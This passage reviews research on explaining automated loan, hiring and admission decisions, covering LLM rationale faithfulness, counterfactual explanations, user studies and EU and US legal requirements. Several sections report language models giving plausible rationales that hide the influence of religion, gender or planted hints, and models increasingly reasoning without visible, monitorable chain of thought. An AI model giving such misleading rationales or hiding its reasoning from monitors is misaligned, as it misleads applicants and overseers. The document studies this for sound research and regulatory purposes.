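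Researchers usually test a rationale by changing one detail of the input, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the rationale mentions that detail. In an influential early study of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) designed tasks to elicit unfaithful explanations and found that the models' plausible explanations masked the influence of various biases. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic planted hints in questions given to newer models, which reason at length before answering, and found that the written reasoning did not always disclose the hints' influence.

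In one example from *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

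Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. They first measure how much each detail affects the answers:

effect = average of D(answers after a change ‖ answers before it)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the answers have the same proportions before and after the change and grows as the proportions move apart. In the nursing example, the shares went from 26 and 74 percent to 70 and 30 percent, so the effect of gender is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.26) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.74), or about 0.42. The researchers then count how often the explanations cite each detail. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the details' effects and how often they are cited, across all the details in a question. It is close to 1 if the explanations often cite the influential details and rarely cite the others.

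On 30 ambiguous questions about pairs of people, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. With so few questions, the margins are wide (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on the first set), so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

An explanation can also score well while leaving out something important. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 because its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had the largest effect. They almost never mentioned wealth, which had the second largest. All three models nearly always answered that they couldn't tell, and the two GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often picked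 the man who had asked for help. The question was still just as ambiguous, so ambiguity could not have been the whole reason for their earlier answers.

### Loan, hiring and admission decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on the kinds of decision that explanation laws cover. Seven language models decided whether to approve loans, invite job applicants to interview and admit students. The loan task used 2,500 synthetic applications.

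The researchers had another language model read a few applications and suggest details to test that might matter, such as the applicant's gender or tone. That model then wrote two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without it or with its opposite. The researchers reported a detail if it shifted decisions by more than chance could explain and if, where the two versions received different decisions, at most 30 percent of the rationales cited it.

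Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. In the rationale for the refusal, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern, but in the rationale for the approval, his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither rationale cited religion. Across all 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 more approvals.

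The table shows the details that affected loan decisions without appearing in most of the relevant rationales.

| Detail that raised the approval rate | Models affected | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant is a woman | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Good English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| The applicant belongs to an ethnic minority | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
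| The applicant belongs to a minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |

These effects are small, and most applicants would have got the same decision either way. But some of the effects come from details that an ordinary scoring model doesn't use. The tone of a letter can affect the decision of a language model that reads the whole application, but not the result of the invented lender's formula, which takes only three numbers. An applicant would have no reason to suspect that tone had any effect.

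The test is fairly lenient about what counts as citing a detail. A rationale that called someone's background "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting" counted as citing it, even if the background had changed the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote such remarks, and Arcuschin and colleagues describe it as the most transparent of the seven models. But of the 30 details they reported for the other models, they excluded only ten for Grok because it mentioned them, and for another 17 they found no significant effect on its decisions.

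To check their method, the researchers instructed one model to favour or disfavour certain applicants without saying so. The method detected 85 percent of these planted biases, and it correctly excluded every case in which the model had been told to state the bias openly. The rewritten applications are a weaker point, because they may differ in more than the intended detail. The researchers discarded 42 percent of the candidate details for this reason, but some flawed ones probably remain. All seven models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

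The results describe how a model treats applicants in general. They are weaker evidence about any one applicant, because the researchers collected only one response to each version of an application, and a language model can give different answers to the same text. To learn whether religion decided her case, an applicant would have to run both versions of her application many times, much as Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses per question.

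### What an omission proves

A rationale can be faithful even if it leaves out an influential detail. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint planted by researchers. Every short explanation leaves something out, and United States credit law requires only the principal reasons. If a refusal was mostly due to an applicant's debts and slightly due to her tone, a notice that mentions only the debts could be accurate.

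The religion example is harder to defend. The debt ratio may well have counted against the applicant, but it was the same in both applications. Lipton's rule requires a contrastive explanation to cite a difference between the two cases, so the debt ratio can't explain why the model refused one and approved the other. The rationale was also wrong that the ratio was insurmountable, because the model approved an otherwise identical applicant with the same ratio.

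An applicant who receives only the first rationale can't discover any of this. He would probably conclude that he has to pay off debts, and he would have no reason to suspect discrimination. The lender could find out by running the second version, but it would first have to think of testing whether religion affects the decision.

### Asking a model what would have changed its decision

A refused applicant may want to know what would have led to approval. Counterfactual methods for scoring models search for an answer by running the model repeatedly, whereas a language model may write one without any search.

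In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested how good such answers are. They gave seven language models simple prediction tasks, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns more than $50,000 a year. Each task had two to four inputs and fewer than 2,000 possible combinations, so the researchers could get each model's prediction for every combination. They then knew exactly where each model's decision changed and could look up the nearest counterfactual.

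They then asked the models to change the inputs to flip the prediction, and checked each answer in a new conversation, where the model could not see its earlier prediction. The changes usually flipped the prediction but were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but in the heart disease task its changes exceeded the smallest successful change by half the span of the data on average. When it had to turn a cheap house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46 percent of its answers were the largest house the data allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

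When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, the models tended to change too little. In the income task, the share of answers that flipped the prediction fell from 97 to 36 percent on average. Across all tasks and models, only 15 percent of answers were the nearest counterfactual, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any task.

The applicant to the invented lender needed an income of 3,250 euros. The first kind of answer would be like telling her that 20,000 euros would have been enough, which is true but useless. The second kind would be like telling her that 2,300 euros would have been enough. She might get that raise, apply again and be refused, still without understanding why.

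Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task 50 times for one model, and 91 percent of the answers that had failed still failed under every wording. These errors therefore don't seem to come from predictions that vary with the wording. Neither more capable models nor those that reasoned at length did clearly better.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit movie reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classifications would change. Larger models did succeed more often, with each doubling in size raising the success rate by about 12 percentage points. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because this study included models with as few as one billion parameters, while the smallest in the earlier study had 27 billion. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the text each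 edit changed, but they did not check whether a smaller edit would have worked.

When they asked the models to name the key reasons for a classification before editing the text, the edits became smaller and more closely matched the passages that people considered important, but flipped the classification less often. A lender that judged explanations by how sensible they looked would therefore prefer the less faithful ones.

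A lender can at least check whether a language model's counterfactual would have changed the decision before sending it, by entering the changed application several times, each in a new conversation. To find out whether a smaller change would also have been enough, the lender has to search, as it would with a scoring model. The search is harder with a language model because a written application can vary in far more ways than a few numbers can.

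### Reasoning recorded before the decision

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they give an answer. The answer may include a separate, shorter explanation, which can differ from the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 such models. In 55.4 percent of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer. In another 11.8 percent, it acknowledged the hint in neither place. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

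This is a good argument for keeping the model's reasoning as well as its explanation, if the lender can get it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which summarises vendors' documentation from May 2026, OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic offered several display settings and some of its models left the reasoning out by default. A lender that stores a summary has a second text written by a model, and it may leave out the detail that mattered.

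Even a model's full written reasoning may have had little to do with its decision. An early test by Lanham and colleagues, described in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), compared a model's answers with and without written reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the researchers argued, there is no strong reason to believe the reasoning is faithful. A changed answer doesn't prove the reasoning faithful, since a model can rely on what it writes and still leave out other influences. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a capable model may use its written reasoning when it has it and reach the same answer another way when it doesn't.

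One argument for trusting written reasoning, that a model can't solve a sufficiently hard problem without it, is getting weaker. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down, and that some changes in architecture also improve this unwritten reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which solved maths problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes.

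Most loan applications are probably easier than those maths problems, so a model that can solve the problems without writing anything down can presumably also reach a refusal before it writes the first reason.

### Logs of fixed rules

A program that follows fixed rules can produce a step-by-step rationale that lists the steps it actually took. The invented lender's program can record each operation as it performs it, from assigning points for each of the applicant's three figures to making the comparison with the threshold.

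Anyone with the formula and the applicant's figures can repeat the calculation and check every line. If the log gave the wrong weight for income, the total would not add up. Rerunning a language model doesn't check its stated reasons in this way, because getting the same decision again doesn't show that those reasons produced it.

The log is reliable only if the program that made the decision also wrote the log, and it includes anything that happened outside the formula, such as a loan officer overriding the result. A complete log may still be a poor explanation for the applicant, and the CJEU has held that describing every step in detail is not enough. Someone has to shorten the log and choose the main reasons, and that choice again requires a reference applicant.

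Lenders can also combine the two kinds of system. Suppose a language model reads a letter from the applicant's employer and enters "one year in the job", and the formula then calculates her score. The log accurately records every step after that entry, but not how the model arrived at it. If the letter said six years, the applicant can spot the mistake in the log and prove it with the letter. Correcting it would raise her score to exactly 60, and the lender would have to approve her.

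A language model can also turn the finished log into a readable letter. The model may still misstate something, but the lender can check each figure and reason in the letter against the log before sending it.

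## Studies of affected people and legal experts

Checking the figures in a refusal letter against the lender's log doesn't show whether the applicant will understand the letter. To test this, researchers show people automated decisions with different explanations, or with none, and compare their answers. Some researchers measure whether people feel informed, and others whether they have understood the system correctly. Neither measure shows whether an explanation helps people act, for example to get a mistake corrected.

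Suppose the invented lender writes to its applicant that an income of 3,250 euros would have been enough. She may say that she now understands the refusal. A researcher could test this by asking her whether the lender would approve someone like her who earns 3,000 euros and has no loans. The lender would approve that person, whose score would be 60 + 5 = 65, but she can't work this out from the letter. Even if she could, she might not be able to get the refusal reversed.

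### Perceived fairness

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied how fair people find automated decisions. They wrote fictional cases in which a computer refused someone a loan or a promotion, denied a driver the cheapest car insurance, froze a bank account or moved a passenger off an overbooked flight. Each case came with no explanation or with one of four kinds:

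- input influence, a feature attribution;
- sensitivity, a counterfactual explanation for each input;
- the most similar past case;
- statistics on people in the same demographic groups.

Participants then used a five-point scale to rate statements such as "I understand the process by which the decision was made".

In the larger online experiment, 325 people in five groups each judged 12 cases, and each group saw one kind of explanation or none. The kind of explanation mostly made no difference, but it did detectably affect whether people found the process fair in the loan cases and whether they found the factors appropriate. The reported test statistics imply that it accounted for only about 3 and 6 percent of the variation in those answers, respectively.

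The differences were clearer in a second experiment, in which 65 people saw all four kinds of explanation for the same person. The kind of explanation accounted for roughly 4 to 8 percent of the variation in perceived fairness and related judgements. People gave the lowest ratings to decisions explained by a similar past case, particularly compared with those explained by counterfactuals. These tests compare the four kinds with one another, so they don't show whether any is better than no explanation.

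Binns and colleagues also interviewed 19 people in person as they worked through 15 cases each. Some objected to any use of statistics about other people, and the paper's title quotes one of them. Others accepted a refusal more readily if the explanation offered a realistic way to succeed. One participant approved of a lender that turned a man down but told him that £2,000 more income, or a smaller loan, would have been enough: "reject him, but give him alternatives".

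The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and did not base them on a real model, so the study could not test whether anyone understood a model correctly. The participant who liked the alternatives had no evidence that the refusal was right. A lender that wants fewer complaints could therefore benefit from sending counterfactuals even when its decisions are poor.

### Understanding and trust

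Experiments that test people's understanding give mixed results. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2009 experiment by Lim and colleagues in which several kinds of explanation improved people's performance compared with no explanation. It also notes that in some studies counterfactuals took more mental effort and did not always outperform other explanations.

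van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared explanations in the form of rules with explanations in the form of examples, for a system that helps people manage their diabetes. They measured how well people understood the system, how far the explanations persuaded them and how well they did the task.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) lists that study among those that could not confirm an objective improvement in understanding from counterfactuals. It lists a 2022 experiment by Warren, Keane and Byrne both there and among the studies that found an improvement, presumably because the experiment made more than one comparison. Results on how people feel are more consistent. People who receive counterfactuals generally report finding them useful and satisfying.

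Röber and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 236 people estimated house prices with the help of a prediction program. They randomly assigned each person to receive no explanation, a feature attribution, an ordinary counterfactual with single values, or a counterfactual with a range for each feature. For the invented lender, a range might be "an income between 3,250 and 4,000 euros". An applicant given this range, rather than a single value, can see that slightly more than 3,250 euros would also be enough.

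Participants first estimated each house's true price while looking at the program's prediction and any explanation provided. Compared with no explanation, the average error fell by 0.164 with ranges, 0.123 with single values and 0.097 with attributions, in the units of the study's statistical model. Only the improvement with ranges was statistically significant. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues write that their results establish the superiority of ranges.

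Next, participants had to guess what the program would predict for new houses, without any help. This is closer to what a loan applicant needs, because she has to work out how the lender would treat her if her circumstances changed. None of the explanations made people significantly better at these predictions.

Finally, participants chose between the program's prediction and their own. Those who had received ranges chose the program more often than those who had received no explanation. Their estimated odds of doing so were more than 50 times higher, though estimates this large often arise when many participants make the same choice nearly every time. The other two kinds of explanation had no significant effect, and the effect of ranges disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house.

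Relying on the program was sensible in this task because participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But if a lender has used the wrong data to refuse an applicant, a good explanation should make her trust the decision less.

Other recent experiments report higher ratings without showing that people understood more, since a fluent but wrong explanation might well earn similar ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts made by explanation software, with and without an explanation written by a language model. On a five-point scale, the text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 (about a third of a standard deviation) and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01 (about a quarter). *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found higher trust and perceived understanding when people could interact with counterfactuals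 than when they read static explanations, although interaction sometimes took more mental effort.

### Which counterfactuals people prefer

Search programs usually look for the smallest change that would lead to approval, but developers have rarely checked whether people judge explanations the same way. Keane and colleagues knew of no study showing which measure of distance matches what people consider close. They cite experiments by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with one. The invented lender's applicant might therefore prefer "no loans and an income of 2,750 euros" to "an income of 3,250 euros", even though a program that counts 1,000 euros, one year and one loan equally would choose the second.

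In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly. They asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about whether a mushroom was edible, how overweight a person was or whether a patient had heart disease. Participants judged whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the prediction seemed accurate. The researchers compared these ratings with seven standard measures, including the number of changed inputs and the distance from the original case.

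The measures matched the ratings only weakly, and the results depended heavily on the dataset. Combining several measures did not reliably improve the predictions. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, so some measures may be moderately related to what people like. Participants also tended to disagree about the same explanation, so no single measure could have matched all of their ratings.

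*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) measures how people differ in the changes they would accept to get credit. Its 41 participants considered fictional credit refusals, chose between pairs of ways to get approved, and gave their reasons. In a first session, the researchers estimated how much each feature mattered to each person. They then gave each person 34 refusals based on those estimates, and used some of the choices to infer how much change in a feature the person would accept. A lender could use these limits to search for advice that suits a particular applicant. But participants only chose between pieces of advice, and did not have to follow any of it by earning more income or paying off debt.

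Most methods have not been tested with users at all. Keane and colleagues' review of 100 counterfactual methods found that only about a fifth to a quarter had been through a user study (the paper gives both 21 percent and 25 out of 100). Only seven had been compared with another method in a user study. A newer survey by Nauta and colleagues (2023), which covered explanation methods in general, put the share tested with users at 20 percent, according to *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025). Röber and colleagues cite a figure of 7 percent for counterfactual methods, but this may be Keane and colleagues' count of comparisons rather than a new figure.

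### What legal experts made of the explanations

State and colleagues asked specialists in EU data protection law whether the output of common explanation software would satisfy the GDPR. They contacted about 30 experts, and nine completed an online questionnaire in which they acted as a bank's internal legal adviser. The researchers also held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

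The bank in the study used a random forest trained on 1,000 German credit records from the 1970s. The researchers updated the records by changing Deutsche Marks to euros and telephone ownership to electric car ownership. The experts considered two refused customers, one the model had correctly rated as high-risk and one it had rated wrongly.

Every expert saw a "global" SHAP chart, which shows how much each input matters on average across all customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a pair of SHAP charts for that customer, a table from DiCE with two altered versions of the customer that the model would approve, and the output of LORE, a method that gives one rule for the refusal and another for approval.

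These explanations were close to raw software output. In one DiCE example, the model would have approved the customer with an overdrawn current account instead of no current account, and at least three financial dependants instead of at most two. LORE's rule for approval required a "checking_account" value above 0.50, on a rescaled range that would mean nothing to a bank customer.

The table summarises the experts' answers to the multiple-choice questions.

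| Explanation (number of experts) | Enough information on the reasons? | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP (9) | No | No | No |
| SHAP for the customer (8) | No, by a small majority | Evenly split | Clearly not |
| DiCE (6) | No agreement | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE (4) | No | Half said no, half were undecided | Opinions varied |

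The experts found different faults in each explanation. The global chart contained nothing about the individual customer, and one expert suspected it was misleading about the effect of moving money from savings to a current account. The SHAP charts for the individual were hard to read, and several experts wanted plain text instead of or alongside a chart. LORE's rules left unclear what would happen if something else in the customer's life also changed.

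Two interviewees also wanted the bank to justify the decision, not only explain it. One said that most of the explanations lacked "the lines of argumentation that you would want to make as a person". For instance, a chart showing that a customer's job counted against her does little to help her argue that the bank should not have considered it.

The experts disagreed most about counterfactuals. One thought counterfactuals would let customers check that the bank had entered their data correctly. Another thought they would please customers by showing them how to improve their chances, but did not see how they could help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. One expert did not consider a counterfactual an explanation at all if the customer could not act on it.

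Opinions also differed on whether to combine global and individual explanations, and on how much information to include. Questionnaire respondents showed no concern about conflicts of interest between bank and customer, but one interviewee saw "conflicts in many dimensions". The experts gave similar answers whether or not the model had been right about the customer. This is reasonable, since a customer doesn't know in advance whether her refusal was a mistake.

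The study is too small to establish what lawyers generally think. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, acknowledge that some of their questions were leading, and told the experts to assume the bank's explanations were truthful. The experts also had to guess what an average customer would understand, because no customers took part. They probably answered before the CJEU's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which gave guidance on what an explanation must contain. One interviewee called the explanations a good intermediate stage before a final product, and the experts might have responded better to a carefully edited letter based on the same output.

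### What people want to be told

Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, surveyed 62 members of the public and 37 bank employees. Of the members of the public, 98.4 percent thought that banks owe customers an explanation when they refuse a loan. The table shows what they wanted the explanation to include.

| Content of the explanation | Share of the public in favour |
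|---|---|
| A full list of the criteria used | 83.3% |
| A list of the bank's concerns | 81.7% |
| Who decided the application | 53.3% |
| The role that AI played | 43.3% |
| The particular individual who made the decision | 31.7% |

The bank's concerns are similar to the principal reasons that American lenders must give, while a full list of criteria goes further. The two groups differed on the concerns, which were the least popular item among the bank employees. About half of the employees (51.3 percent) thought a customer's right to an explanation should outweigh the bank's trade secrets.

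Lui and colleagues conclude that people want to know the weights of the criteria and how to improve their creditworthiness, but their published results provide little support for this. None of the reported percentages concerns weights, and the only evidence that people want advice on improving their chances is one participant's written answer. The survey therefore provides no evidence on whether most people want counterfactual explanations.

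Participants had clearer views on who should explain the decision. Email was acceptable to 88.1 percent and a phone call from a person to 49.2 percent, but only 6.8 percent wanted to hear the reasons from a chatbot. The survey did not cover emails drafted by a language model and checked by a person.

The researchers recruited members of the public through email and social media and did not specifically look for people whom a bank had refused. Refused applicants may well have other priorities, such as correcting a wrong record, which was the issue in one complaint to the German consumer federation vzbv.

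### From fictional cases to real refusals

No participant in these experiments risked losing a loan. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their cases were hypothetical and that participants could not ask for a human review or appeal. Only a quarter of the 325 people in their larger experiment had ever applied for a loan.

A refused applicant usually receives one letter from one lender, so the experiment in which each group saw a single kind of explanation is probably more relevant to her. The differences were smallest in that experiment. The results from people who compared four explanations may apply to someone who approaches several lenders.

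Online participants may also understand explanations better than the average applicant would. In Liedeker and colleagues' study, 78 percent had a degree, and on average they rated their experience with machine learning at 2.67 out of 4. However, a real applicant has more reason to read the letter carefully, and she can notice factual errors in it, such as a listed loan that she has already repaid. Participants cannot notice such errors in a fictional case, because the researchers supply all the facts.

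This is a serious gap, because finding such mistakes is one of the main purposes of a right to an explanation. None of these studies measured whether explanations led to successful challenges. The closest evidence is the legal experts' opinions on whether a customer could contest a decision, but no customer tried to do so.

*What to explain when explaining is difficult?*, by Asghari, Birner and colleagues, describes a real challenge that succeeded in Finland. A tribunal prohibited a lender's practice in 2018 after an investigation found that a man would have got his loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. A single case can't show which kind of explanation helps people most, but a lender could test this by sending different kinds of letter to refused applicants at random and counting how many in each group found a mistake and got the decision changed.

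## Analyses that match methods to legal duties

Without results from such a trial, a lender has to judge which explanations satisfy the law by comparing the wording of the rules with the known properties of the methods. Several researchers have made this comparison, and they disagree most about counterfactuals.

### The legal case for counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 to address a legal problem. They thought the GDPR gave people no binding right to an explanation, and that companies would struggle to honour one anyway. They doubted that anyone could explain a neural network's internal logic to a layperson, because a network can have more than ten million parameters and human working memory holds about seven items. A counterfactual avoids this difficulty because it describes how the result depends on facts about the person. It also discloses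 little about the model, which protects trade secrets.

Their argument that counterfactuals help people contest decisions starts from Article 16 of the GDPR, which lets people correct inaccurate data but doesn't oblige the controller to tell them which data influenced a decision. Someone might have to check tens of thousands of items for errors. If she receives a counterfactual that mentions income, she at least knows to check her income.

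How much this helps depends on what happens after she complains, which the GDPR leaves open. Wachter and colleagues describe four possibilities:

- A person decides again and ignores the model.
- A person decides again and takes the model's output into account.
- A person checks the data, and the model decides again.
- The model decides again without any human involvement.

An explanation of the original decision has little practical effect if the new decision-maker ignores the model, but it can help in the other three cases. If a person makes the new decision, it is not solely automated, so Article 22 no longer protects the applicant against it.

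Wachter and colleagues wanted controllers to give counterfactuals on request for every automated decision, favourable or not, even if a human took part. The controller would have to compute them at the time of the decision or keep a copy of the model, because a later version might produce different counterfactuals. The controller could also promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions within a set period. Such a promise would have protected the applicant in the invented loan example, whose pay reached 3,250 euros just after the lender had raised its threshold from 60 to 65.

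The CJEU's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has made part of this argument out of date. Wachter and colleagues wrote that counterfactuals "meet and exceed" the GDPR's requirements, but they read the GDPR as requiring a general overview of the processing. Controllers now have to explain the procedure they actually applied, and a single counterfactual may not cover it. Wachter and colleagues also warned that counterfactuals may be insufficient where people need to understand how a system works, and that they don't supply the statistical evidence needed to assess racial bias.

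### Hidden assumptions

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines counterfactual explanations together with the principal reasons that US credit law requires. Both kinds of explanation pick out only a few inputs. The paper identifies four assumptions behind the belief that such a selection will be useful.

One is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. The invented lender's applicant found that changing jobs can undo the benefit of a raise. But if she gets her raise after another year with the same employer, she needs only 3,000 euros instead of 3,250 (60 + 10 − 10 = 60). Or suppose someone could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the job for six more months. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, they might as well wait.

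Another assumption is that statistics about past applicants are enough to compare different inputs. Two lenders with different data could then give the same person different advice, as with groups A and B earlier.

The researchers also question the assumption that each input matters only to the decision at hand. For example, someone who plans to change employers for better health insurance would be unwise to stay in their current job because they were refused a loan.

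The last assumption is that the model is stable, gives only yes-or-no answers and is monotonic, meaning that moving an input in the recommended direction never makes the result worse. A model might instead favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. An American notice that lists only "length of employment" would not tell an applicant whether she had been in her job for too short or too long a time. Lenders also set interest rates. A borrower who learns that a higher income would get her a loan may not know that this loan is expensive, and that she could have qualified for a cheaper one by reducing her debts.

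The methods of Ustun and colleagues and of Karimi and colleagues deal with some of these problems, but only if someone supplies the missing facts. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could tailor its advice only by learning about the applicant's health, family and plans. They call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to respect her choices. People tell their lawyers such things, but a lawyer has a duty to act in the client's interest. A lender has no such duty, and if it chooses which interest rate to explain, it could choose the most profitable one.

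Offering several counterfactuals leaves more of the choice to the applicant, but enough of them reveal the model. For the invented lender, three are enough. The score is a weighted sum with a threshold of 60, and the applicant could have just passed with 3,250 euros, with six years in the job, or with no loans and 2,750 euros. Anyone who knows this can calculate the weights of 20, 5 and −10.

Barocas and colleagues also warn against treating counterfactuals and principal reasons as interchangeable. Principal reasons are the factors that counted most against an applicant, even if she can't change them. A search for counterfactuals favours the factors that are easiest to change, so it could lead her to believe that she controlled the result when it depended largely on her race.

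### Scoring ten methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to measure how well explanation methods match the duties in the AI Act. They selected ten methods that each appeared in at least ten of 30 recent surveys and rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. A legal expert among them identified which of these properties each duty requires.

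For Article 86, the right of affected people to an explanation, they consider five properties in three groups. The score for each group is

group score = sum of (λ × rating ÷ 5) ÷ sum of λ

where λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partly required one. The final score is the average of the group scores. A method is out of the running if it can't explain an individual decision after the fact, which excludes one of the ten.

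| | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Names only inputs that mattered | 5 | 5 |
| Misses no input that mattered | 5 | 3 |
| *Faithfulness* | *1.00* | *0.80* |
| Stability | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to manipulation (λ = 0.5) | 4 | 4 |
| *Robustness* | *0.80* | *0.40* |
| Brevity | 3 | 4 |
| *Complexity* | *0.60* | *0.80* |
| **Score for Article 86** | **0.80** | **0.67** |

For example, DiCE's robustness score is (1 × 1/5 + 0.5 × 4/5) ÷ 1.5 = 0.40. SHAP ranks first because it has the top mark for faithfulness and a good mark for stability. The Anchors method is second with 0.68, and LIME is last with 0.40, calculated the same way.

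DiCE gets the lowest possible stability rating, 1, because its search starts from random points and can settle on different answers each time. SHAP gets a 4, and this difference accounts for the whole gap between DiCE's score of 0.67 and SHAP's 0.80. A low stability rating for SHAP would be reasonable in some settings, since Hwang and colleagues found that its top factors could change completely between two runs. DiCE's rating applies to that one program, not to counterfactual methods in general. A lender whose model is a weighted sum could use Ustun and colleagues' solver, which does not start from random points.

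Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings of 5 for SHAP's faithfulness apply only to exact Shapley values. Many programs only estimate these values. According to the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, an applicant can't reliably use even exact values to tell whether a small raise would help.

The ratings also call for caution because ChatGPT drafted them. Sovrano and colleagues reviewed the drafts against the literature and changed every one, so the final numbers are their own judgement, but the drafts could still have influenced them. The paper reports no ratings by independent experts. The rankings stayed the same when the researchers shifted the legal weights λ by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings themselves, which are more doubtful. They describe the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance.

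None of the five properties measures whether an explanation helps someone contest a decision. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure, which SHAP and DiCE cannot provide because they analyse only the model.

### Requirements in different fields of law

The best method for one legal duty may be a poor choice for another. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares three fields of European and German law using a list of 17 properties. It takes 12 from Nauta and colleagues' survey and adds five about the process, such as whether people can object to a decision and whether an organisation can store the explanation. *XAI Desiderata* (Němeček, Krutský and colleagues, 2025) has since used the list in work on evaluating methods for governance.

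| Field of law | Purpose of the explanation | Who reads it | Recommended form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company law | Directors check whether a model's advice is plausible | Laypeople and experts in the subject | Feature attribution or similar |
| Data protection | Affected people understand a decision and object to it | Laypeople | Counterfactuals together with feature attribution or similar |
| Product safety and liability | Developers find defects | Machine-learning experts | Explanations of the whole model, or an interpretable model |

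The entry on company law is based on a 2011 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which allows directors to rely on outside experts only if they carefully check the advice for plausibility. Fresz and colleagues apply the same standard to advice from a model.

The requirements differ widely on stability. A developer looking for defects can use a method that gives a new answer on every run, because each answer may reveal another fault. But an applicant who receives two conflicting explanations cannot tell which is right. DiCE's low stability rating would therefore count against using it in a refusal letter but would hardly matter in debugging.

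Fresz and colleagues think counterfactuals alone may not be enough for data protection, because they reveal little about how the system reached its decision. They cite the Advocate General, who advised the CJEU in the SCHUFA case that an explanation should cover both the method of calculating the score and the reasons for a particular result. His opinion did not bind the court, but the court took a similar position in its 2025 judgment. The invented lender could follow Fresz and colleagues' recommendation by adding to its counterfactual that the applicant scored 15 points lower for time in the job and 10 points lower for income than people who had narrowly passed.

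Faithfulness is the hardest requirement to meet, since post-hoc methods generally can't guarantee it. As a substitute, Fresz and colleagues suggest comparing the results of several methods. They admit that agreement doesn't prove the methods right, and Krishna and colleagues' experiments suggest that a lender would often find that the methods disagree. Fresz and colleagues would also like applicants to know how confident the model was, but this information could help an attacker discover whose data the developers used to train it. Fresz and colleagues conclude that current methods do not fully satisfy the law in any of the three fields.

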